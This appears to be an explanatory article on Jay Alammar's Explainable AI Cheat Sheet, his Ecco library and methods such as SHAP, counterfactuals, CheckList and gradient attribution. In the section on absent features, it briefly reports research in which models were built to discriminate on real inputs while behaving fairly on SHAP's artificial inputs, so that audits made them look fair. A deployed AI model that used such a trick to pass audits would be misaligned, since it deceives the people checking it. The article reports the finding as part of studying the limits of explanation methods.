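# Jay Alammar's Explainable AI Cheat Sheet and the methods it classifies

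## What the cheat sheet contains and how it came about

Explainable AI, which many writers call interpretability, is a family of methods that help people understand a machine-learning model or its predictions. A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a sentence, into an output, such as a decision or the next word. It does this using numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Explanation methods are needed because nobody writes those numbers by hand, and a neural network has so many of them that reading them doesn't show why it produced a particular output. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as the statistician Christoph Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning. A bank that turns down a loan still owes the applicant a reason, and an engineer who finds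 a mistake needs some idea of where it started.

Jay Alammar is a machine-learning engineer whose illustrated blog posts, especially *The Illustrated Transformer*, have taught many readers how language models work. In 2021 he was at Arpeggio Research, building Ecco, an open-source Python library for looking inside such models. That spring he published the Explainable AI Cheat Sheet, a web page with a 14-minute video, a reading list and a one-page graphic that sorts explanation methods into categories. The video's description, which Kim (2021) reposted that June in *Explainable AI Cheat Sheet*, offers "an accessible and gentle introduction", and the page is best read as an overview for newcomers.

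### The five categories

Five of the reading list's seven headings name kinds of method: interpretable models, model-agnostic methods, model-specific methods, example-based methods and neural representation methods. That count matches the video's title, *Explainable AI Cheat Sheet - Five Key Categories*. The other two headings are "Other methods", for work outside the five, and "Pitfalls", for the ways explanations go wrong. The examples given here are standard in the wider literature and may differ from those in Alammar's graphic and spoken commentary.

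An interpretable model is simple enough for its own structure to serve as the explanation. For example, a decision tree for loans might ask only whether the applicant earns more than 30,000 a year and whether she has missed a payment in the past two years. Anyone can trace the path from her answers to the decision. Interpretability depends heavily on size, and Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short trees and very sparse regressions, if he used it at all.

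A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Permutation feature importance, for example, can measure how much a loan model relies on income. It shuffles the income column in a table of past applicants, so that each person gets somebody else's income, then runs the model again to see how much its error rises. The procedure is the same for a decision tree and a neural network.

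Model-specific methods look inside the model, so each works on one kind of model. For a neural network, researchers can compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input value changes very slightly, and highlight the words or pixels where that rate is large. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have their own measure, Gini importance, which is based on how the trees split the data.

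An example-based method explains a decision by presenting a case. The refused applicant might learn that the model would have approved someone identical to her except for a debt smaller by 3,000. This is usually called a counterfactual explanation.

Neural representation methods examine what a network's internal values encode. A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers and passes on new ones. The transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021), which presents the library of the same name, shows the model GPT2-XL producing the year of Shakespeare's birth as two tokens, 15 and 64, because its vocabulary has no single token for 1564. The model starts with a list of numbers for each token and revises the list layer by layer. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan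 and colleagues, 2024) describes these revisions as additions from two sources: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into scores for possible next tokens. Neural representation methods examine the intermediate lists. For instance, one can train a small classifier to predict from a token's list at a middle layer whether the token is a noun. If the predictions are accurate, the list contains that information.

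### Where the categories overlap

Each of the five categories has its own criterion for membership. One concerns the model, two the access a method needs, one the form of the explanation, and one the thing being explained. A method can therefore fit two categories at once, and many do. By contrast, Molnar's current scheme arranges its questions in a fixed order.

| Alammar's category | What puts a method there | Where Molnar places such methods |
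|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models | People can read the model itself | Interpretable by design |
| Model-agnostic | Inputs and outputs are enough | Post-hoc, model-agnostic, then local or global |
| Model-specific | The method uses the model's internals | Post-hoc, model-specific |
| Example-based | The explanation is a case | No category of its own: counterfactuals and prototypes are model-agnostic, while adversarial examples and influential training data come under neural networks |
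| Neural representation | The internal values are what needs explaining | Post-hoc, model-specific, as learned features and concepts |

The counterfactual about the smaller debt is example-based. It is also model-agnostic, since one can find it by altering the application and watching the decision. Neural representation methods are all model-specific by definition, because they use the model's internal values. One common technique fits three headings. To learn what a neuron does, a researcher collects the inputs that make it respond most strongly. This is example-based because the explanation consists of examples, a neural representation method because it explains part of the network's interior, and model-specific because it requires access to that interior.

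Feature attribution covers any method that scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. Some of these methods are model-agnostic and others are model-specific, and Alammar draws on both kinds within a page. He explains the purpose of attribution with a picture of a husky, asking whether the image model recognized the animal or only the snow behind it. The example comes from the paper that introduced LIME, a model-agnostic method that fits a simple model to the complex one's behavior around a single input. Ecco instead computes its scores from gradients, which is a model-specific approach.

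The two routes, altering the input and using gradients, are closely related. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, a library for explaining language models, offer four attribution methods of the first kind and six of the second, all through the same interface. A user who runs LIME on a cheerful sentence sees its words colored, with "thrilled" the strongest, and would get a similar display from a gradient method. The researchers point out that a gradient is the limiting case of an alteration as its size approaches zero. They also warn that similar scores from different methods can mean different things. Keeping the two groups separate is therefore still useful, because knowing which heading a method came from gives a reader at least a first clue about what its scores measure.

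Molnar's scheme first separates interpretability by design, where the developer trains only models that people can read, from post-hoc methods, which are applied after training. Only post-hoc methods are then classified by the access they need to the model. Model-agnostic methods are further divided into local methods, which explain individual predictions, and global methods, which describe average behavior across a dataset. Alammar's sheet has no heading for this last distinction, which may be the most useful one to add for practical readers. Someone might ask why a bank's model refused a particular applicant, which is a local question, or how much the model relies on income in general, which is a global one, and an answer to either can be a poor answer to the other.

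Fixed order does not remove the overlaps, as Molnar says himself under the heading "The lines are blurred". His neatest case is linear regression, the textbook interpretable model. Such a model predicts by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

To explain one prediction, take a feature's contribution and subtract its average contribution in the data:

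φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ − βⱼx̄ⱼ

Suppose a model prices flats at 3,000 per square metre. For a flat of 70 square metres, where the average is 60, floor area accounts for 210,000 − 180,000 = 30,000 of the difference from the average price. This contribution is a Shapley value. Shapley values divide a prediction fairly among features, and most people class them as a model-agnostic method because of tools such as SHAP. So reading an interpretable model and applying a post-hoc method can involve the same arithmetic. Boosted trees are also hard to classify. People generally count these large ensembles as uninterpretable, but if the developer limits every tree to a single split, the result is close to a generalized additive model, which is a sum of one readable curve per feature.

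He advises accepting the fuzziness and mixing approaches, which seems right for the cheat sheet too. Its headings work well as a list of things to look up, but badly as categories if each method must belong to exactly one.

### From Ecco to the cheat sheet, and then to Cohere

Alammar made the cheat sheet after half a year of work on how language models operate internally. The PyPI changelog for his Python library Ecco has an entry dated 20 November 2020 with the note "Allowing the project some fresh air." His first article using the library, *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models*, was also published in 2020. It let readers hover over a generated word to see which input tokens contributed most to it, or pick out groups of neurons that fired together. *Finding the Words to Say* followed in January 2021 and covered the hidden state, the list of numbers that a transformer holds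 for a token after a given layer. The cheat sheet was online by 4 May 2021.

The cheat sheet covers a much wider range of methods than the Ecco library. Ecco's attribution scores are model-specific, and most of the rest of the library belongs under neural representations. Ecco has no tools for building decision trees or finding counterfactuals.

Alammar's next videos on the subject returned to narrower topics. A copy of his channel listing, whose newest entry is *Learn how ChatGPT and DeepSeek models work*, gives the videos' order and lengths but not their dates. After the cheat sheet, with some unrelated videos in between, it lists *Neural Activations & Dataset Examples* (13 minutes), *Probing Classifiers* (11), *Inspecting Neural Networks with CCA* (19) and *Behavioral Testing of ML Models* (12). The first three concern neural representations. Probing uses the small classifier described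 above, and CCA, canonical correlation analysis, scores how similar two sets of internal values are. The fourth covers behavioral testing, which, like CheckList, a test method for language models, checks what a model does on small, deliberate cases, much as programmers test software, without examining its internals.

The Ecco paper appeared in August 2021 among the system demonstrations at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Like the videos, it covers probing and CCA, so viewers already had an introduction to parts of the library.

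Alammar's work changed direction in 2021, when, according to The Org's career profile *Jay Alammar*, he left Arpeggio and joined Cohere, which trains language models and sells access to them. On the front page of his blog, under the later post *Remaking Old Computer Graphics With AI Image Generation*, he wrote that he enjoyed "the convenience of problem-solving with managed language models", which spared him the work of loading models and managing memory. Ecco depends on that work because it wraps a model that the user has loaded and records the model's internal values as it runs. A developer who reaches a model only through a company's interface usually sees little beyond inputs and outputs, and so can mainly use the model-agnostic methods on the sheet.

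Alammar's later videos are about prompts, tokenizers and agents. *Books* lists him and Grootendorst as co-authors of *Hands-On Large Language Models* and *An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents*. PyData's 2025 speaker biography, *Jay Alammar*, gives his position at Cohere as Director and Engineering Fellow.

### Reception of the sheet and of the library

There is little evidence of how people received the cheat sheet. A third-party video page, *explainable ai cheat sheet*, showed about 41,000 plays in mid-2024, and Kim's blog reposted the video within weeks, with its description and no comment. This shows that people came across the sheet, but not whether anyone organized a course or a project around its five categories. The available evidence of classroom use is for Alammar's other work. Stanford slides on model visualization cite the first Ecco article, and on his blog he lists Stanford, Harvard,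 MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon among the universities with courses that feature *The Illustrated Transformer*.

Ecco's use is better documented than the sheet's, but that should not count as evidence for the sheet. An undated snapshot, SourcePulse's *ecco by jalammar*, lists 2,044 stars, which are bookmarks left by users of the code-sharing site GitHub. In July 2021, *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* applied Ecco to a model that predicted from clinical text whether a patient would die in intensive care. For one patient whose death the model had correctly predicted, the researchers used Ecco to reduce the neuron activations to 12 patterns and highlight the words that went with each. They found this helpful for spotting terms that might be related, which is a modest conclusion and probably a fair one for a single case.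 They used another library, Captum, for the attribution scores.

At the time of the ACL paper, Ecco could collect neuron activations from GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, but its attribution feature worked only on models based on GPT-2. Later versions added support for the T5 and T0 models and a range of attribution methods from Captum. Development then slowed sharply. RepositoryStats (2025) lists ten releases, the latest being version 0.1.2 from 9 January 2022, and 33 open issues as of February 2025. PyPI offers the same version, with a description that reads "alpha release of a research project" and "Not production ready".

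Researchers who built newer tools have treated Ecco as a predecessor or left it out. Tufanov and colleagues name it among six existing tools that they say "focus only on specific parts of the decision-making process". Such tools can score input tokens or show which neurons respond to a text, but they do not identify the components that mattered for a given prediction. Ecco works from how strongly neurons fire, whereas the LM Transparency Tool ranks them by how much they contributed to the step under inspection, and a neuron can fire strongly while contributing little. Tufanov and colleagues were promoting a rival tool, but their description does match Ecco's design, which puts attribution, hidden states and neuron activations in separate views that the user has to connect. In December 2025, Poché and colleagues compared Interpreto with more than a dozen other libraries, including Captum and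 SHAP but not Ecco.

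## Interpretable models, model-agnostic methods and explanation by example

Much of the cheat sheet is useful to someone who can't inspect the inside of a neural network or isn't using one. The simplest option is to choose a model that people can understand directly.

### Decision trees and nearest neighbors

To build a loan tree like the one described earlier, a training algorithm starts with all past applicants in one group and finds the condition that best separates those who repaid from those who defaulted. It then splits each resulting group in the same way. In *Decision Trees*, Sokol describes the prediction as the majority class among the training cases in the final group, or leaf. Suppose 200 past applicants earned more than 30,000 and had missed a payment, and 130 of them defaulted. The tree predicts that a new applicant who meets both conditions will default, and the bank can fully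 explain the prediction by telling her the two conditions and how many of the 200 defaulted. She can also see that a clean payment record would have put her in a different leaf.

K-nearest neighbors, which is on Alammar's list, stores past cases, finds the k most similar to the new one and predicts the majority outcome among them. With k = 5, the bank might show the applicant five earlier borrowers, four of whom defaulted. The prediction comes entirely from those five cases, but which cases are selected depends on how the developer measured similarity. If income is counted in single euros and missed payments in units, a gap of 500 euros outweighs any realistic difference in missed payments, so the method selects borrowers with similar incomes. The method also learns no weights or rules that could summarize how it works overall. And if each case has hundreds of columns, showing five of them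 explains very little.

Even in k-NN, a case can be part of the calculation without being necessary to the result. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) studies how deleting the displayed neighbors from the training data affects a prediction. If the bank deletes one of the four defaulters, the sixth-nearest borrower takes that person's place in the vote. Even if the replacement repaid, the vote is still three to two for default.

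### Should high-stakes models be readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 percent of the time differs from it on one decision in ten, and the user doesn't know which ones.

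A model built to explain another model can match its predictions while using different features. The news organization ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of what COMPAS predicts even if COMPAS never uses race.

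Rudin's alternative comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, a rule stays in the model only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The resulting model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors as input. Forms that long are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

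The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because the secret formula that the three rules matched may not be complicated. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO is a better test. The organizers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize. Rudin suspects this is common, because a limited dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

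However, not every model called "interpretable" is easy to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already pointed out that a deep tree, an unwieldy rule list or a linear model with very many features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A balanced tree 20 levels deep needs only 20 checks for one prediction, but it has more than a million leaves, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Short linear models can also be misread. Lipton notes that the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The objection about size applies more to the label "interpretable" than to Rudin's method, which penalizes every extra rule. The flu example is harder to answer because it applies to small models too.

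Rudin's argument is weakest for language. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or income, and a column holding the third word of each sentence would have no such meaning. No short rule list, small tree or plain nearest-neighbor method comes close to a neural network at translating or writing text. Researchers have tried to get both a network's abilities and a simple method's interpretability. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) combines a network with explanation by similar cases, because k-nearest neighbors lacks important capabilities of networks. For now, anyone who wants to understand a language model has to explain an opaque one.

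### How Shapley values divide a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which computes Shapley values. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised these to divide a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the change in the model's output when it is given the features' values.

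A model with two features, A and B, might output 10 with neither feature, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both. Shapley's rule divides the increase of 50 between the two features. How much A adds depends on whether B is already present, so the rule averages each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be added.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
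| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A receives 30 and B receives 20, which together make 50.

A few fairness conditions justify averaging over orders, because they lead to the same answer. The rise consists of 20 that A brings alone, 10 that B brings alone, and 20 more that appears only when both are present. Each part can be treated as a separate game. A player who adds nothing to a game should get nothing, so A gets all of the first part and B all of the second. Players who contribute equally should get equal shares, so A and B get 10 each from the third. If shares from separate games add up, A gets 20 + 10 = 30 and B gets 10 + 10 = 20.

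For n features, the score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. SLDS-LMU's *Shapley Values*, a set of teaching slides from Munich, works through a game with three players, who can arrive in six orders. Player 1 adds 1,000 in three of them, 2,000 in one and 3,000 in two, for an average of about 1,833.

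The scores lose information. Suppose another model gives 10 with neither feature, 40 with A, 30 with B and 60 with both. The features don't interact in this model, since A adds 30 and B adds 20 in either order. Its scores are again 30 and 20, so a user who sees only the scores can't tell the two models apart.

Computing time is another problem, because the number of sets doubles with each feature and exceeds a million at twenty features. Software can sample some of the orders, or use Kernel SHAP, which switches features on and off in many combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. LIME works in much the same way but uses weights chosen by rule of thumb. Kernel SHAP uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the regression's coefficients equal the Shapley values.

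### What it means for a feature to be absent

The example took the output "with A alone" as given, but most models can't run without a value for B. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common ways to supply one. The software can insert a fixed reference value, such as zero. It can draw values from the data without regard to the features already present (the marginal definition). Or it can average over the values that are plausible given those features (the conditional definition). The marginal and conditional definitions agree in general only if the features are independent.

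When features are correlated, the marginal definition creates inputs that don't exist. Suppose a model prices flats from floor area and number of rooms. To score the area of a 25-square-metre studio, the software keeps the area fixed and takes room counts from other flats, so the model has to price a 25-square-metre flat with six rooms. No such flat was in the training data, so the price may be close to arbitrary, but it still counts towards the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a third feature is always the product of the first two, so almost any substituted value breaks the rule. The paper also describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial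 ones, so that Kernel SHAP made them look fair.

The conditional definition avoids impossible inputs but can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses the example f(X₁, X₂) = X₁. Suppose X₂ always equals X₁, their average is 0, and both are 4 in the case being explained. Under the marginal definition, X₁ scores 4 and X₂ scores 0. Under the conditional definition, each scores 2, because knowing either value is enough to predict 4. If an auditor drops X₂ from the list of features, X₁ goes back to 4, although the predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues worry about this when one feature is sensitive, such as race, and the other is a stand-in for it.

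The right definition depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the formula uses should get the marginal one, while an investigator looking for a proxy for race needs the conditional one. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of tools such as TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, use the marginal definition by default. How clear an explanation seems is a poor guide to which definition to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest rating for clarity to a variant that draws every absent feature separately, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

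Many writers call the marginal version "interventional", which can mislead readers because the intervention changes only the model's input, not anything in the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A negative score for asthma would describe that model correctly, but a hospital that took it to mean that asthma protects people would withhold the treatment that had kept them alive. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a subtler example, in which a measurement G depends on both diabetes and another factor, C. High values of C get negative scores, as if C prevented diabetes, but the real reason is that a high C already accounts for a high G, which leaves less reason to suspect the disease. Shapley scores can't be used to distinguish these cases from real causes without outside knowledge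 of what causes what.

### Counterfactuals, prototypes and influential training examples

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as reducing the debt by 3,000, rather than dividing the prediction among the features. Anyone can check it by running the altered application through the model. Molnar counts this directness in its favor in *Methods Overview*, since SHAP and LIME add a layer of estimation on top of the model. But it is hard to define the smallest change, because paying off 3,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, who would find it easier to earn a little more. Rudin similarly objects that the minimal change can differ from person to person and may depend on facts that aren't in the database.

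Prototypes are representative cases. They can summarize a dataset, and some neural networks use them to make decisions. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might match the head, throat and feathers to those of a clay-colored sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. The displayed examples are the ones the network used. Lipton also covers a different method, which takes an ordinary trained network and finds cases with similar internal values. The network represents these cases alike, but it didn't use them to reach its answer.

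Influential training examples are the ones whose removal would change the model's behavior. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the results. This takes too much computation to be practical for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect or study a related question instead. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented OLMoTrace, which finds passages in an answer from one of the institute's OLMo language models that appear word for word in the training data. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, which helps with checking a suspicious fact or spotting copied text. It doesn't establish that the document influenced the answer, because thousands of others may contain the same phrase. The search also misses documents that shaped the answer without sharing its wording.

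### CheckList and behavioral testing

CheckList, which the sheet's reading list puts under "Other methods", is a way to find a model's mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a grid, with rows for abilities such as vocabulary, negation and the handling of names, and columns for three types of test.

A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. For example, the model should classify "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet about flights, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline shouldn't raise the sentiment score. The last two tests don't need labeled data, because the tester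 compares the model's predictions with each other.

The researchers tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives the percentage of cases each one failed.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
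| Invariance: change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These results show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still lack a basic skill. BERT was right on 91.5 percent of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed most of the cases where the negation came at the end. The numbers are from older models and don't measure how current ones perform.

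CheckList also helped the team behind Microsoft's service, which already tested carefully, find many previously unknown bugs in a session of about five hours. In a separate study, 18 practitioners each had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found 6.2 significant bugs on average, those given only the list found 5.5, and those given neither found 2.2, so most of the gain came from the list.

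Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that they are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they are fair. A failure doesn't reveal its cause. A model that misreads "but it wasn't" may be ignoring the last words, may be giving "awful" too much weight, or may have seen too few such sentences in training. Each cause would need a different repair, and the failure rate can't be used to tell them apart.

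## Attribution from gradients and attention

An engineer with access to a network's internals can also look for the cause of an error by measuring which input words the output was most sensitive to. The cheat sheet covers this approach in its model-specific category, and Ecco's saliency view applies it to language models.

### How Ecco scores a token

Ecco takes the language model's score for the token it produced and works backwards through the layers to each input token's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents that token at the start. This gives the gradient, or rate of change, of the score for every number in the embedding. Ecco multiplies gradient and embedding entry by entry, so the method is called gradient times input. Alammar gives the score of input token i as

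sᵢ = ‖ ∇ₓᵢ f_c(x₁, …, xₙ) ⊙ xᵢ ‖₂

Here f_c is the score of output token c, xᵢ is the embedding of input token i, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The double bars are the L2 norm, which squares the entries, adds them and takes the square root. Ecco then divides each token's score by the total, so that the shares add up to one. With two tokens and embeddings of only two numbers, the calculation might look like this:

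| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Product | L2 norm | Share | Sum of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (1.5, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 | 25% | 7 |
| Second | (1, −2) | (−9, 6) | (−9, −12) | 15 | 75% | −21 |

Ecco doesn't compute the sum in the last column, which keeps the sign that the norm discards. The sum estimates how much the token changed the score compared with an embedding of zeros, assuming that the gradient stays the same between the two. By that estimate, the first token raised the score by 7 and the second lowered it by 21. Ecco would still give the second token the darker color, since its colors show how sensitive the output was to each token but not whether the token raised or lowered the score.

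Other software keeps the sign. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines gradient times input as the sum of the product's components, so two tools can use the same name and rank tokens differently. In a sum, large components can cancel, as when a product of (8, −8) adds up to zero. Alammar chose the norm because Atanasova and colleagues found in 2020 that it performed better than the alternatives. They tested text classification, where a model picks from a few labels, and the result may not hold when a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

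### What the Shakespeare example shows

In his first Ecco article, Alammar applies the method to GPT2-XL as the model generates the year of Shakespeare's birth. For the token "15", 53 percent of the importance falls on Shakespeare's name, 22 percent on "year" and 14 percent on "born". For the next token, "64", 60 percent falls on the name.

This is what one would hope to see if the model were recalling a fact about Shakespeare. But the percentages are shares of a total, so they would add up to 100 even if the output were barely sensitive to anything. The 53 percent doesn't mean that the name supplied 53 percent of the model's confidence. The percentages also don't show where in the network the date is stored, or what the model would do with another name. A user could test another name by asking about Cervantes, who was born in 1547. A model that has learned both dates should answer 1547,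 while one that has only learned to link old writers with the sixteenth century might get just the "15" right. Alammar recommends this kind of follow-up in the Ecco paper, where he treats visualizations as a starting point for hypotheses that an experiment could disprove.

The example also does not specify what "15" is compared with. The words "year" and "born" may matter because they make a number likely, and the name because it indicates the century. Ferrando and colleagues describe a contrastive version, devised by Yin and Neubig in 2022, which takes the gradient of the difference between two output scores, such as "15" minus "17". A word that raises both scores equally does not affect the difference. They illustrate the method with the question of why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have".

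### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the model only very close to the input, where the model may be flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function equal to min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. The method therefore gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

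Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros. It then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

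Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They argued from mathematical conditions like completeness because no experiment they could think of would distinguish between a bad model, a bad attribution method, and strange model behavior on altered inputs.

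### Two tests on the cheat sheet's reading list

Two papers on Alammar's reading list tried experiments anyway, both with image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used the simpler idea. If a map of important pixels reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of a trained network, Inception v3, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and compared the maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels to more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images, so the networks had memorized labels unrelated to the pictures.

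Randomizing the network's weights changed the plain gradient maps, as it should. It hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, even when every weight was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any model.

Once the top layers were random, the signed scores from gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost no correlation with the original ones, but the absolute values were still correlated, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. The input itself causes much of this, because a pixel with the value zero gets a score of zero whatever the gradient is. Ecco's norm keeps only magnitudes, so it discards the signs, which responded best to the test. The problem may be milder in text, which has no equivalent of a black background.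 A user can check by running the same prompt through a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights and comparing the colors.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the data and the task. On images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, instead deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest. But a network may fail on the altered images only because it was not trained on images with missing pixels. Deleting 90 percent of pixels at random cut a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. Hooker and colleagues therefore deleted pixels from the training images too and trained new networks from scratch, five for each condition.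 The better a method is at finding informative pixels, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be.

| How the 90% of pixels to delete were chosen | ImageNet accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41% |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than chance. The last two methods did far better. They compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image, then average the squares or take the variance. Just squaring a single gradient map, which removes the sign, brought it slightly above chance. This favors Ecco's choice to ignore direction, whereas the randomization test counts against it. Both findings can hold, because magnitudes can indicate which parts of an image are informative while revealing little about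 the particular network.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that blurring a finished map can improve its retraining score, even though blurring adds no information about the model. One kind of blur lowered the retrained model's accuracy, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. They trace this to the shape of the deleted area. When 90 percent of the pixels were deleted from a set of bird photographs, accuracy was 62 percent if the deleted pixels were scattered at random and 5 percent if they formed one random rectangle. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' large advantage may come from deleting pixels in clumps.

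### Is attention an explanation?

Attention weights seem to offer the same information without gradients. An attention layer gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Many researchers have colored words by these weights and presented the coloring as the reason for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on tasks such as judging film reviews. They mainly used LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, with one attention layer on top. They first compared how attention and gradients ranked the words, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the average rose to about 0.65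 on both. They attribute this to the LSTM's internal values at each word already containing information from the words around it, so a weight on that position applies to more than that word.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classed as showing diabetes. Those predictions depend on a few words, and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

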